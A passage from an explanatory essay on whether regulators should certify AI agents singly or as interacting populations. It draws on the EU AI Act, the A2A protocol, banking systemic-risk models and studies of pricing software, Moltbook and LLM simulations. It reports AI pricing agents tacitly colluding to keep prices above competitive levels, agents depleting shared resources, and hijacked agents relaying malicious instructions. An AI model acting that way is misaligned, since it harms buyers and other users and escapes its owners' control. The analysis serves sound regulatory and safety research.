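# Should regulators certify AI agents individually or as interacting populations?

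## What is being certified: an agent, a system or a population?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools, with little human approval between steps. An agent booking a trip might search for flights, compare fares, fill in the forms and pay. Companies already use agents in customer service, purchasing and software development, and laws require some of these agents to be checked before sale or use. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most comprehensive of these laws. Like most product-safety law, it applies to one product from one company at a time.

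Agents also interact with one another. A shopper's agent may bargain with a shop's agent, and a dozen sellers' pricing agents may continually react to each other's prices. Some harms arise only from these interactions, so a regulator who has approved every agent separately may still miss them. This raises the question of whether regulators should certify each agent or the interacting agents as a group.

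### What an agent is

Most current agents have a large language model at their centre, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's government, describes how software called a harness runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action such as a web search or a payment, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Additional software gives the model tools or a memory. The report does not count a program without the loop as an agent, so a chatbot that only answers questions is not one.

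The AI Act does not define "agent". It regulates "AI systems", and Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that this category is broad enough to include every agent. They identify agents by five traits: breaking a goal into sub-tasks, calling outside tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each, changing things in the world (sending an email, moving money), and adjusting the plan based on results.

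Even certifying a single agent is complicated, because many agents run on a model that another company made. The law can then regulate both the general-purpose AI model, which can do many distinct tasks, and the system built on it. Under the EU AI Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the market, and its deployer is whoever uses it under their own authority. One agent can therefore have a model provider, a system provider and a deployer that are all different firms.

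A single agent design can run as many separate instances, each with its own context. These instances interact with other agents, but a certificate would presumably attach to the design they share.

### How agents come to meet

Reid and colleagues use the word "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message or a file that both agents edit. Two coworkers' assistants may never message each other and still make conflicting bookings in a shared calendar.

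Markets link agents in the same indirect way. According to Reid and colleagues, major retailers run systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Buyers are beginning to use agents too. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders of two banks authorise an agent to complete purchases for them.

Shared protocols, which are agreed formats for messages, let agents deal with each other directly. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and databases, while the Agent2Agent Protocol, or A2A, connects agents to other agents (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). Google announced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software, that June. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps of an exchange. An agent that wants something done fetches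 another agent's "agent card", typically from a standard web address. The card names the provider, the tasks on offer and the accepted ways of logging in. The first agent logs in and sends a message. The second either answers at once or opens a task, which it may pause to request more information, and returns a document or data when the task is done.

Two details of A2A matter for certification. An agent that sends a request receives only what the other agent returns and has no access to that agent's reasoning, memory or tools. Nobody operates A2A centrally, and agents can find each other through private registries or direct configuration, so there may be no complete list of participants.

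It is uncertain how much of this traffic there is. The A2A project says that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that it is in live use in supply chains and financial services. Backing a protocol is easier than using it, however, and Rijo reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that companies rarely set out to connect their agents to one another, apart from coding tools that hand sub-tasks to helper agents. These interviews don't measure the whole economy. Reid and colleagues also found that consumers' agents were starting to appear as "users" of services that firms had built for people. Retailers disagree about how much access to give these agents, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open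 the Door* (2026).

### One agent, one system or one population

A regulator could aim a certificate at the single agent. It could also aim at a multi-agent system, meaning several agents that one responsible party builds or runs as one product. Or it could aim at a population: agents from different providers or deployers that affect one another, with no single party in control of all of them. (Reid and colleagues call any set of linked agents a multi-agent system, whoever runs it. The narrower sense is more useful where the issue is who would hold the certificate.)

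The difference between a multi-agent system and a population depends on who controls the agents, not on how many there are. A company may run hundreds of agents from several vendors and still have a multi-agent system, because it can reconfigure or switch off every one of them. Two agents from different firms that negotiate a delivery date are a population, because neither firm controls both.

In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Mila institute in Quebec who also works at Microsoft AI, makes a similar distinction between the coordination of agents under one provider and interactions across organisations, which nobody can fully see. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat linked components that together serve one high-risk purpose as a single AI system. An ordinary product check could then cover many multi-agent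 systems, but not agents under separate control that share no such purpose.

Populations also differ from one another. In the Australian report, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents.

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a second company agent, which makes the booking.
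- **Federated governance.** Several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under common rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a host. The pricing agents of rival sellers in an online marketplace are of this kind. Each seller governs its own agent, and the marketplace sets terms for all.
- **Open environments.** No common authority exists. A personal agent that checks its owner in for a flight on the open web, or pursues a refund through an airline's customer-service system, may be dealing with another agent that nobody has vouched for. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any such counterparty may be hostile.

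Singular governance thus gives a multi-agent system, federated governance a population with a rule-setter, and open environments a population without one.

The boundaries between tiers are less firm than the scheme suggests. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation chooses to enter the federated or open tier, but they also warn that a customer or supplier may bring an agent to a service designed for humans. The company's in-house system then has an outside member, perhaps without the company's knowledge, and a certificate for the in-house system would cover only part of what is running.

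### What certification consists of

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a shared vocabulary for certifiers from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the term as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The AI Act uses the same term for the check that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Certification in the strict sense is a statement by an independent body that the object has passed. A provider's statement about its own product is called a declaration. Both require someone to decide first what the object is.

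To certify a fire extinguisher, the certifier needs a defined object, in this case a particular model, and a written requirement, such as a size of fire that it must put out. A laboratory tests samples by a fixed procedure, and the certifier reviews the results and decides whether to certify the model. The manufacturer is responsible for the product and must correct the problem if it fails. After certification, the certifier can repeat its checks at intervals, which ISO and IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirement.

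On paper, a single agent has every element that certification needs: an object, a requirement, a test, a responsible party and a certificate that someone can withdraw. In practice, certifying one is already awkward, because conventional risk assessment asks for a full list of the activities under review, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues report that many agent projects never leave the experimental stage because assessors will not sign off on behaviour they cannot characterise. A multi-agent system has the same elements but is harder to test.

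With a population, each element needs a separate answer. ISO and IEC do not rule out a population as an object of assessment, since their list of possible objects includes products, systems, persons and organisations, "or any combination thereof". The difficulty is deciding which agents belong to the population. A marketplace can list the agents that its sellers have registered on a given day, but the list may be different the next week. The open web has no such register.

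It is easy to imagine a requirement for a whole population, such as a limit on how much market prices can swing within an hour, but someone with authority over the participants has to adopt it. ISO and IEC also specify that the requirements must exist before an audit begins, which limits what an audit can do about harms that nobody has thought of yet.

Interacting agents can in principle be tested together. Reid and colleagues recommend letting all the agents, configured as they would be when deployed, interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. The number of possible states multiplies as agents are added, and the same starting point can lead to different results, so testers need many repetitions. A firm also cannot load a competitor's agent into its own test environment. Firms whose agents share an environment can test jointly if its rules provide for it. Otherwise, a firm has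 to build stand-ins for the other agents, which may not resemble the real ones.

The element a population most clearly lacks is a responsible party. Many providers each supply part of the population, but none supplies all of it. A marketplace operator comes closest because it writes the terms and runs the infrastructure, but it did not build the agents and cannot inspect them the way their owners can.

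How withdrawal works depends on who is responsible. ISO and IEC define withdrawal as revocation of a certificate by the body that issued it, which is clear in practice for a fire extinguisher. If a certifier revoked a population's certificate, someone would still have to stop the agents. A marketplace can suspend or block sellers' agents, as Amazon blocks outside shopping agents. Reid and colleagues find that in open environments, no central party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across deployments.

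So a population under federated governance has most of the elements in some form, if the environment's host is willing or obliged to supply them. A population in the open has little more than a test that researchers could attempt.

### Emergent behaviour

The reason to certify anything larger than an agent is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that appears only through interaction and that a test of one agent cannot reveal. A failure involving several agents is emergent only if it meets both conditions.

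Suppose one agent invents a sales figure, a second uses it in a forecast, and a third orders stock based on that forecast. The loss may be large, but its cause is a fault in the first agent, which a good test of that agent could have found. Reid and colleagues class such cases as cascading failures, which start from one agent's error, and list separately the behaviours that no agent shows in isolation. They cite a study by Barrak of a chain of planning, executing and reviewing agents, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure.

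The Sydney booking is harder to classify. In Reid and colleagues' account, the chatbot passes on an accurate request that omits the departure airport. The booking agent makes an assumption that is usually right, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Neither agent has obviously malfunctioned. But a tester could see the booking agent guess by giving it the same kind of incomplete request on its own, so the failure is not emergent on the narrow definition.

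Rival pricing agents can produce an emergent effect, one that a test of a single agent would not reveal. Each agent may learn from experience alone that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. Prices then settle above the competitive level, even though no seller asked for collusion and the agents exchanged no messages. Testing one agent against a fixed list of prices would reveal no problem, but testing it among simulated rivals might well reveal the pattern. Whether the effect is emergent therefore depends on what counts as a test of one agent. Such a test ordinarily means testing the agent in isolation, and by that standard the pricing effect is emergent.

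A cascade is a reason to test single agents better, and perhaps to check how agents hand work to each other. Even perfect tests of agents in isolation would not detect emergent behaviour in the narrow sense.

### The possible answers

One answer is that regulators should certify only individual agents. Each agent would pass or fail on its own, any approved agent could deal with any other, and other branches of law would handle harms from their interactions. Nugteren suggests that competition law may be the better tool against agents that behave like a cartel.

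At the other extreme, regulators would certify only populations. A group of interacting agents would receive a certificate if it met requirements for joint behaviour, and the agents would not need individual approval.

Mixed approaches combine elements of individual and population certification. A regulator could keep certifying single agents but add requirements for how they behave around other agents, such as how they respond to competitive pressure or conflicting instructions. It could certify each agent before sale, then monitor the population, with the power to halt it. It could certify the host of a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and hold the host responsible for the agents it admits. Or it could set requirements by tier, and require a population certificate only where a host exists to hold one.

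## How can agents that are safe alone be unsafe together?

Certifying only individual agents is enough if safety is compositional, meaning that a group is safe whenever each of its members is. *Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus* calls it a "fallacy of composition" to consider a financial system stable because each firm in it is stable. It recounts that supervisors began to look for risks in the system as a whole after the financial crisis.

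*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses a small mathematical example to show that combining safe agents does not always produce a safe system. In the example, a sender only sends its own fixed number. A receiver runs a dangerous program if a particular number arrives, and otherwise does nothing. Sender 1 is harmless alone, and so is receiver 1, because no message reaches it. When the two are combined, sender 1's number makes receiver 1 run the dangerous program. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are harmless together because receiver 2 responds to a different number.

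Therefore, no list of approved agents can permit every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. To permit every safe pair, a regulator must list sender 1 and receiver 2, and also sender 2 and receiver 1. But this also permits sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe. The regulator could exclude every unsafe pair with a stricter list, for example by leaving out every receiver, but this would ban safe pairs too.

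Agents that pass their own tests are more likely to cause harm together through feedback, correlated failure, strategic interaction or contagion than by design, since commercial agents aren't built to be harmful in combination.

### Feedback

Feedback occurs when agents react to a change in a way that makes the change larger. Suppose that trading agents sell part of their holdings whenever the price falls. After a 1% fall, each agent sells enough to push the price down by a further 0.02%, and it reacts to later falls in the same proportion. With N agents, the first round of selling lowers the price by g = 0.02N per cent. The agents react to that fall as well, which lowers the price by g² per cent, and then by g³. As long as the gain g is below 1, the total fall in per cent is

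1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

A single agent turns the 1% fall into about 1.02%. Ten agents have a gain of 0.2 and turn it into 1.25%, and 40 agents turn it into 5%. With 50 agents the gain is 1, so every round of selling is as large as the one before and the total fall has no limit. Nothing in the agents' rule would stop the fall, though a real price would stop falling when the agents ran out of things to sell or buyers stepped in.

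The fall also grows faster as more agents are added. The first ten add only a quarter of a percentage point, while going from 40 to 45 doubles the fall from 5% to 10%. A regulator watching agents being added would see little wrong until the population was close to the limit.

A unit test, meaning any test of one agent in isolation, would accurately show that the agent sells modestly and barely affects the price, but it would leave out how many other agents there are and what they do. If 20 agents that buy after a fall joined the 40 sellers, and each buyer's effect was equal and opposite to a seller's, the gain would drop from 0.8 to 0.4 and the total fall would shrink from 5% to about 1.7%, even though the sellers themselves had not changed.

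Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, that good behaviour by the parts of a system does not always produce a good overall effect, and that bad behaviour does not always produce a bad one. For example, an agent that buys into every falling market might fail a test of prudence and still steady the price. The best-known case of runaway selling by automated traders is the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

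### Correlated failure

Agents can also fail together without affecting one another. In a correlated failure, many agents fail in the same way at the same time, for example because they share a model.

If 100 agents each fail on 1% of days, an average of one agent fails per day, whether their faults are independent or shared. If the faults are independent, the chance that all 100 fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, so in practice it never happens. If all the agents run on one model and every failure comes from a fault in that model that affects them all at once, all 100 fail together on 1% of days, or three to four days a year.

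In the population with independent faults, at least one agent fails on 63% of days, but ten or more fail together only about once in 13 million days. In the population with a shared fault, 99% of days pass without a failure, and all 100 agents fail on the other 1%. If each failure only means that one customer needs a refund, both populations cost the same on average. If the agents order medicines for hospitals, the difference matters much more, because people can work around one failed agent but may have no substitute for all 100.

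Real populations lie somewhere in between, but even a little sharing has a large effect. Suppose one in a hundred of each agent's failures comes from a component that all of them use. The chance that all fail at once is then about 1 in 10,000 per day, or once in 27 years, compared with 10⁻²⁰⁰ per day if their failures were independent.

If 100 agents each fail 1% of the time, testing them separately would give the same result whether or not they fail on the same inputs. To find the correlation, a tester would have to give all the agents the same inputs and compare their failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. No single party can easily do this, and the report lists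 it as a shared responsibility.

### The regulator's dilemma

Measures that make each institution safer can also make institutions more alike. Beale and colleagues (2011) studied this problem in banking in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank that diversifies, spreading its money over several kinds of asset, is less likely to fail. But if many banks diversify in the same way, their holdings become similar, and several banks are more likely to fail at once. A regulator that gives extra weight to avoiding multiple failures therefore faces a dilemma, because the holdings that are best for each bank are not the best for the system.

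*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) had reached a related result with a model of two banks. *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) restates the model in formulas. Each bank starts with one asset. The value of each asset is equally likely to be anything from 0 to, say, 100, and the two values are independent. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than a threshold, say 10. Each bank then has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

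If the banks then swap half of their assets, they have identical holdings. Each bank fails only if the two assets average less than 10, which has a probability of 2%, but whenever one fails, the other does too. The chance of a joint failure therefore doubles to 2%. The formulas also cover partial swaps.

| Share of assets swapped | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
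| None | 10% | 1% |
| A quarter | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Half | 2% | 2% |

The rise in joint failures does not depend on the particular numbers. When both assets are worth less than 10, any mixture of them is too, so swapping prevents none of the original joint failures. It also creates new ones. If one asset is worth 2 and the other 16, only one bank fails without diversification, but both fail with full diversification. However, in this model, full diversification helps an individual bank only if its chance of failing was initially below one half.

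Wagner concludes that full diversification is undesirable when a systemic crisis, in which many institutions fail together, does more damage than the separate failures would. In the table, swapping half instead of a quarter lowers each bank's risk by 0.7 percentage points but raises the joint risk by the same amount. Swapping a quarter is therefore better if the extra damage from a joint failure exceeds that of two single failures. For no swapping to beat a full swap, the extra damage would have to equal that of 16 single failures. When the extra damage is moderate, the model therefore supports diversifying less, or less uniformly, but still diversifying.

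Cadenas and colleagues accept these probabilities but dispute the conclusion. Banks and their regulators commonly measure risk by value at risk, the loss that a bank will exceed only with some small, chosen probability. They argue that diversification makes both the individual banks and the system safer by this measure. To get the result for the system, however, they add the two banks' positions together, so that one bank's surplus can cover the other's shortfall, as it would if the banks merged. The combined figure is a poor guide to how many separate banks fail at once, which is the regulator's concern in the dilemma.

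Capital requirements can have the same effect as diversification. *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails?* (Zhou, 2010) models a rule that makes institutions hold more capital against losses. The rule reduces the risk each institution takes but strengthens the links between them.

AI agents could face the same dilemma if only one or two general-purpose models made it easy to pass a certification test. Suppose every provider switched to the best of these models, halving each agent's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Each agent's certificate would show an improvement. But if the remaining faults were all shared, the chance of all 100 agents failing at once would have risen from practically zero to 0.5%. The banking models don't show whether providers would converge like this. Requiring many different models also has a drawback, since some of them might be poorly tested.

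### Strategic interaction

Agents can harm the group even when each one works as intended and serves its owner well. This happens when each agent's best reply, the action that serves it best given what the others are doing, makes things worse for everyone.

Suppose several agents are trying to book seats on the same website. Refreshing the page constantly saves an agent five minutes, but the extra traffic delays every user, including that agent, by one minute. Each agent therefore finishes four minutes sooner if it refreshes constantly, whatever the others do. But if ten agents do it, each saves five minutes and loses ten, so they all finish five minutes later than if none had done it.

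Testing one agent alone would show a net gain of four minutes and a slightly slower website. It cannot show the harm to the group, which begins only with the sixth agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the safety literature, lists this kind of failure as a hazard of multi-agent settings, where competing agents can exhaust a shared resource or knock out a service through uncoordinated requests.

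More capable agents would not help, because they would be better at finding their best reply. A provider could restrain its own agent, but its customers would each lose four minutes and the site would be almost as slow as before. A limit has to apply to all the agents, for instance if the website caps requests.

The harm can also fall on people outside the group, as when rival pricing agents keep prices high for buyers. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes unlawful behaviour from merely deviant behaviour, such as two agents colluding to distort prices without doing anything explicitly illegal. Because certification needs a written requirement, it would have trouble with such a case even if the agents were tested together.

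### Contagion

Contagion means that a problem passes from one agent to the next. The problem might be a false claim, or a malicious instruction that one hijacked agent relays to others.

As with the invented sales figure, a good unit test can reveal the original fault but not how far it would spread. Suppose an agent that believes a false claim passes it on to 20 others, each of which believes it 4% of the time. Each fooled agent then fools 0.8 more on average. By the same calculation as in the trading example, a false claim that fools one agent ends up fooling about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 in total. If each agent had 30 contacts instead, it would fool 1.2 more on average, and the claim could spread through much of the population. In both cases, a unit test would show that the agent rejects 96% of false claims.

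Agents can pass a mistake along without malfunctioning. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, describes information cascades in which the first few agents' judgments spread through a group whether or not they are correct. Deferring to a colleague who has already examined a question is often sensible, and a test that paired an agent with a reliable colleague would reward it for deferring.

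The paper goes further and calls topology, the pattern of connections between agents, the primary determinant of whether such systems are safe. This seems too strong, because the design of the individual agents matters just as much. In the example above, halving the number of contacts from 30 to 15 reduces the spread from 1.2 to 0.6, but so does halving the rate at which agents believe false claims.

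These mechanisms can also reinforce one another. According to *A simulation of the insurance industry*, insurers' similar portfolios may make a sell-off worse, and several channels of contagion acting together may raise systemic risk disproportionately. Something similar could happen with agents that share a model. A claim that fooled the first agent would probably fool the others, so the 4% average would badly understate how far it could spread.

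### When safe parts do make a safe whole

Certifying products one at a time usually works. A kettle's certificate does not depend on how many other kettles are in the building, because each kettle draws a limited current and a fuse cuts the circuit if the total is too high. Control engineers formalize this idea in the small-gain theorem, under which two stable systems connected in a loop stay stable if the product of their gains is below one.

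Testing a single agent can help predict failures that arise when agents interact, though it is not enough by itself. In the trading example, a unit test supplies the figure of 0.02%, and anyone who also knows the number of agents can predict the crash. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) overlooks this when it states that collusion, cascading failures and similar dynamics cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations.

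Agents that are safe alone are also safe together under certain conditions. One is that they interact weakly enough to keep the combined gain well below 1 in the largest population that might form. If certification required each trading agent to react a tenth as strongly, 50 agents would turn a 1% fall into only 1.11%, and the combined gain would reach 1 at 500 agents instead of 50.

When agents interact strongly, limiting the total effect of their interactions may be enough to keep them safe. Suppose that each agent can push the price down by at most 0.05% in total before a person has to approve further sales. Fifty agents could then add no more than 2.5 percentage points to the original fall, even though their gain is 1. Bengio and colleagues describe similar measures for AI agents, such as "blast-radius caps", which limit how much damage one failure can do, and limits on how many agents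 can run at once in a session. A session limit applies only to one company's agents, so other companies can still add more.

Damping, where reactions weaken from round to round, can also work. If the agents halved their response each round of selling, 50 of them would turn a 1% fall into about 2.6%, and the selling would then die out.

Keeping interactions weak, bounded or damped can contain feedback and contagion, but it doesn't prevent correlated failure, which can happen without any interaction. To limit correlated failure, the agents' faults must be largely independent, or there must be a backup that doesn't share the faulty component. For strategic interaction to be safe, the action that best serves an agent, given what the others do, must not harm them more than it benefits that agent, or someone must be able to enforce a limit.

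The agents' abilities must also not combine into something dangerous. Suppose one agent can look up customers' card details and another can make payments. Neither can spend the customers' money alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two safe agents can become unsafe in this way, and that this cannot happen if every ability depends on only one other ability. In that case, anything the group can do, at least one member can already do alone.

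This condition often fails in practice. Spera, who works at Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on his method, examined 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks in which software used several tools. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed two or more abilities at once. The figure shows that joint requirements are common, but it doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous, and the tasks did not necessarily involve multiple agents.

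A certifier can check some of these conditions on a single agent, such as how strongly it reacts and whether it has a cap. Others concern the population: how many agents there are, which components they share and which of them are connected. Engineers who verify systems piece by piece account for such outside conditions with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part is verified to behave in a certain way if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. A trading agent's certificate could likewise state that it holds only for markets with at most 40 such agents. If the number grew to 50, the certificate would no longer apply, even though the agent itself had not changed.

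## What has been observed when AI agents interact?

Arithmetic can show that agents that pass their tests individually could still do harm together, but finding out whether they do requires evidence. That evidence comes partly from live markets and websites, where the consequences are real but researchers cannot control the conditions, and partly from controlled simulations with nothing at stake. The strongest field evidence comes from petrol markets and involves software older than agents built on language models.

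### Petrol stations in Germany

Around 2017, petrol stations in Germany began using software that sets prices with machine learning. Harrington (2024) calls petrol retail a natural market for an outside developer of such software, because petrol prices can change several times a day and often move in cycles, rising sharply and then falling gradually.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, measured how pricing software affected fuel stations' margins, the gap between the price of fuel and what it costs the station. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, describe the work in a shorter article of the same name. The software learns from past prices, sales and costs, sets a price, and adjusts it according to how much the station sells. It only sets prices, so it can do far less than an AI agent. But its developers say that most customers let it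 run without human intervention, and rival stations that use it form a population.

The researchers had detailed price records, because Germany makes stations disclose their prices, but they had no record of who had bought the software. They therefore inferred adoption from the changes in behaviour that the software would cause. They measured how often each station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather, then found the week with the sharpest break in each of these four measures. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' advertising suggests that the software became widely available.

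Stations that bought the software may have differed from the rest in other ways that affect margins, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers instead used the adoption rate across each station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. A head office might help its stations with the cost of new software, so a station is more likely to adopt if many others of its brand have done so, whatever is happening in its own neighbourhood. Using this method, they estimated that the software raised margins by about 15%. The estimate would be wrong if brands that encouraged the software also changed their pricing policy in some other way at the same time.

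For certification, the comparison between local markets matters more than the average. Margins did not rise at stations with no nearby competitor, where the software had no rival to react to, much as in a unit test. They rose at stations with local competition, but in markets with two or three stations this happened only if every station adopted the software. The increase in those markets was almost 40%, compared with markets where no station had adopted it. A regulator who tested the software at an isolated station, or at one station whose rival did not use it, would have found no increase in margins.

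The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. An earlier working paper, which Queen's University in Canada lists under Assad's name, found that margins did not change when one of two stations adopted pricing software and rose 28% when both did. Even a large percentage rise in margins can add little to the price. If a station buys fuel at €1.40 a litre and sells it at €1.50, a 40% higher margin adds 4 cents, or less than 3%, to the price.

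The software could have raised margins without collusion if it was simply better at charging more when customers would pay more, but then it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. In markets where all stations had adopted the software, a station was more likely than before to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. If rivals match every cut at once, a cut wins few extra customers, so stations have little reason to make one.

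This is good evidence, though not proof, that the programs softened competition by interacting. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any of the firms. They also could not see whether competing stations used the same program. If the stations did, a regulator could examine one vendor, whose software might be coordinating its own customers, but if the programs were different, no vendor could fix the problem. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of pricing software to find out.

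The campaigners' paper *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) is less careful. It presents as an observed fact that prices in Germany rose when pricing algorithms began reacting to each other, but the original researchers inferred both who had the software and why margins rose. The paper also mentions similar reports about large online retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium, but gives no figures.

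### A website full of agents

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents can post, comment and vote, opened in late January 2026. It let researchers observe a very large live population of language-model agents for the first time.

Counts of Moltbook's agents vary widely. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites the site's own report of more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives over two million registered agents. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents over the first month. The network in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) has only tens of thousands of members. These studies collected their data differently, but the gap suggests that many registered agents did little or nothing.

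Feng and colleagues found that agents responded strongly to social rewards, settled on norms specific to their communities, and enforced those norms across community boundaries. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents show many of the statistical regularities found in human communities. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) gives a more sceptical account, with two possible readings of the data. The first is that Moltbook is "largely a thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, which looks like social media but lacks sustained exchange. The second is that agents may have some kind of social life very unlike ours.

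In all such data, it is hard to tell whether agents influenced each other or were simply similar to begin with. Language models learn from human writing, including forum posts, so agents that share a model might write like each other, and like people on forums, without any influence between them. In that case, a test of one agent could have predicted much of what happened on the site. Enforcement of norms is harder to explain this way, since a rebuke has to be a response to somebody, but an agent may also have learnt from human forums how regulars treat newcomers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show some agents a community's posts, withhold them from otherwise identical agents, and compare what each group wrote.

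Researchers disagree about who was taking part in Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* says that the site has no human users in the loop, while *Structural Divergence* describes a platform on which humans and agents coexist. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* acknowledges a continuing debate about whether the accounts are really agents. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to certify populations, because the disagreement persists even though Moltbook has a host and a register of members.

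The studies also measured conversation, not harm. An agent that copies its neighbours' style on a forum does its owner no harm. Data from Moltbook can't show whether the same agent would copy its neighbours when buying shares or ordering stock.

### Language models as rival sellers

Simulations avoid some of these problems, because researchers know exactly which agents are present and can rerun the same situation with one thing changed. Nugteren describes a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when used together, compared with under 3% when they worked separately.

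In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, set prices for a seller in a simulated market. With no competitor, it reliably found the most profitable price. They then had two such agents compete over several hundred rounds. In each round, an agent saw earlier prices and its own results, set a new price, and left notes for itself for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise its user's long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level, even though the agents could not send each other messages.

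GPT-4 passed the single-seller trial, which tested it in isolation. The same skill at finding profitable prices kept prices high when two agents competed. In their notes, the agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war.

Fish and colleagues found that the result depended on the wording of the agents' instructions. They tried two versions that differed in a few phrases. The version that reminded the agent that undercutting a rival brings in more sales led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Companies that deploy pricing agents write their own instructions, so a certificate for the underlying model would not cover wording that affects prices.

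An artificial market with two sellers is very different from a real industry, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Later models might collude more readily, or might be better at refusing to. The German data make the experiment more believable, because much simpler programs seem to have produced the same effect with real customers. But Clark and Ershov note that in earlier theory and experiments, some algorithms learnt to keep prices high by punishing rivals' price cuts, while other algorithms, or other combinations of them, made competition stronger. A regulator would therefore need to know which programs were in the market as well as how many.

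Clark and Ershov also suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios before use and flag any that punish a rival's price cut in order to keep prices high. This would probably work better for fixed pricing rules than for a language model whose behaviour shifts when a few words of its instructions change.

### Conventions that no agent chose

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how groups of agents come to agree on an arbitrary name. In each round, the experimenters paired two agents at random from a group, typically of 24. Each agent picked a name from a short list, gaining points if the picks matched and losing points otherwise. An agent could see only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a group. Even so, the whole group usually ended up using the same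 name.

It is unsurprising that the agents agreed on a name, since the rules reward matching. The more important finding is that, in some cases where the researchers found no preference in the agents before any interaction, group after group still settled on the same few names more often than chance would explain. This is emergent behaviour in the narrow sense, since a test of one agent would correctly show no bias.

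The researchers also added agents that always used a different name, whatever the others did. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest of the group switched to that name. The number required varied widely between models, so the experiment does not give a general tipping point that a regulator could write into a rule.

It made no difference which name the agents settled on, so the experiment supports only limited conclusions. Agents that handle money or medical records have reasons to resist a convention that serves their owners badly. But many real conventions are nearly as arbitrary, such as which supplier to try first when several offer the same thing, and a bias there would be worth a lot to the favoured supplier. The norms that Feng and colleagues saw on Moltbook suggest that something similar can happen in a far larger and messier group, if those norms came from interaction.

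### Emptying the lake

Fernández Ashman and colleagues mention simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a supply of clean water and used it up. The best known are in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024). In its fishery simulation, five agents fish from one lake over a simulated year. Each month they decide how much to catch and can then discuss it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes.

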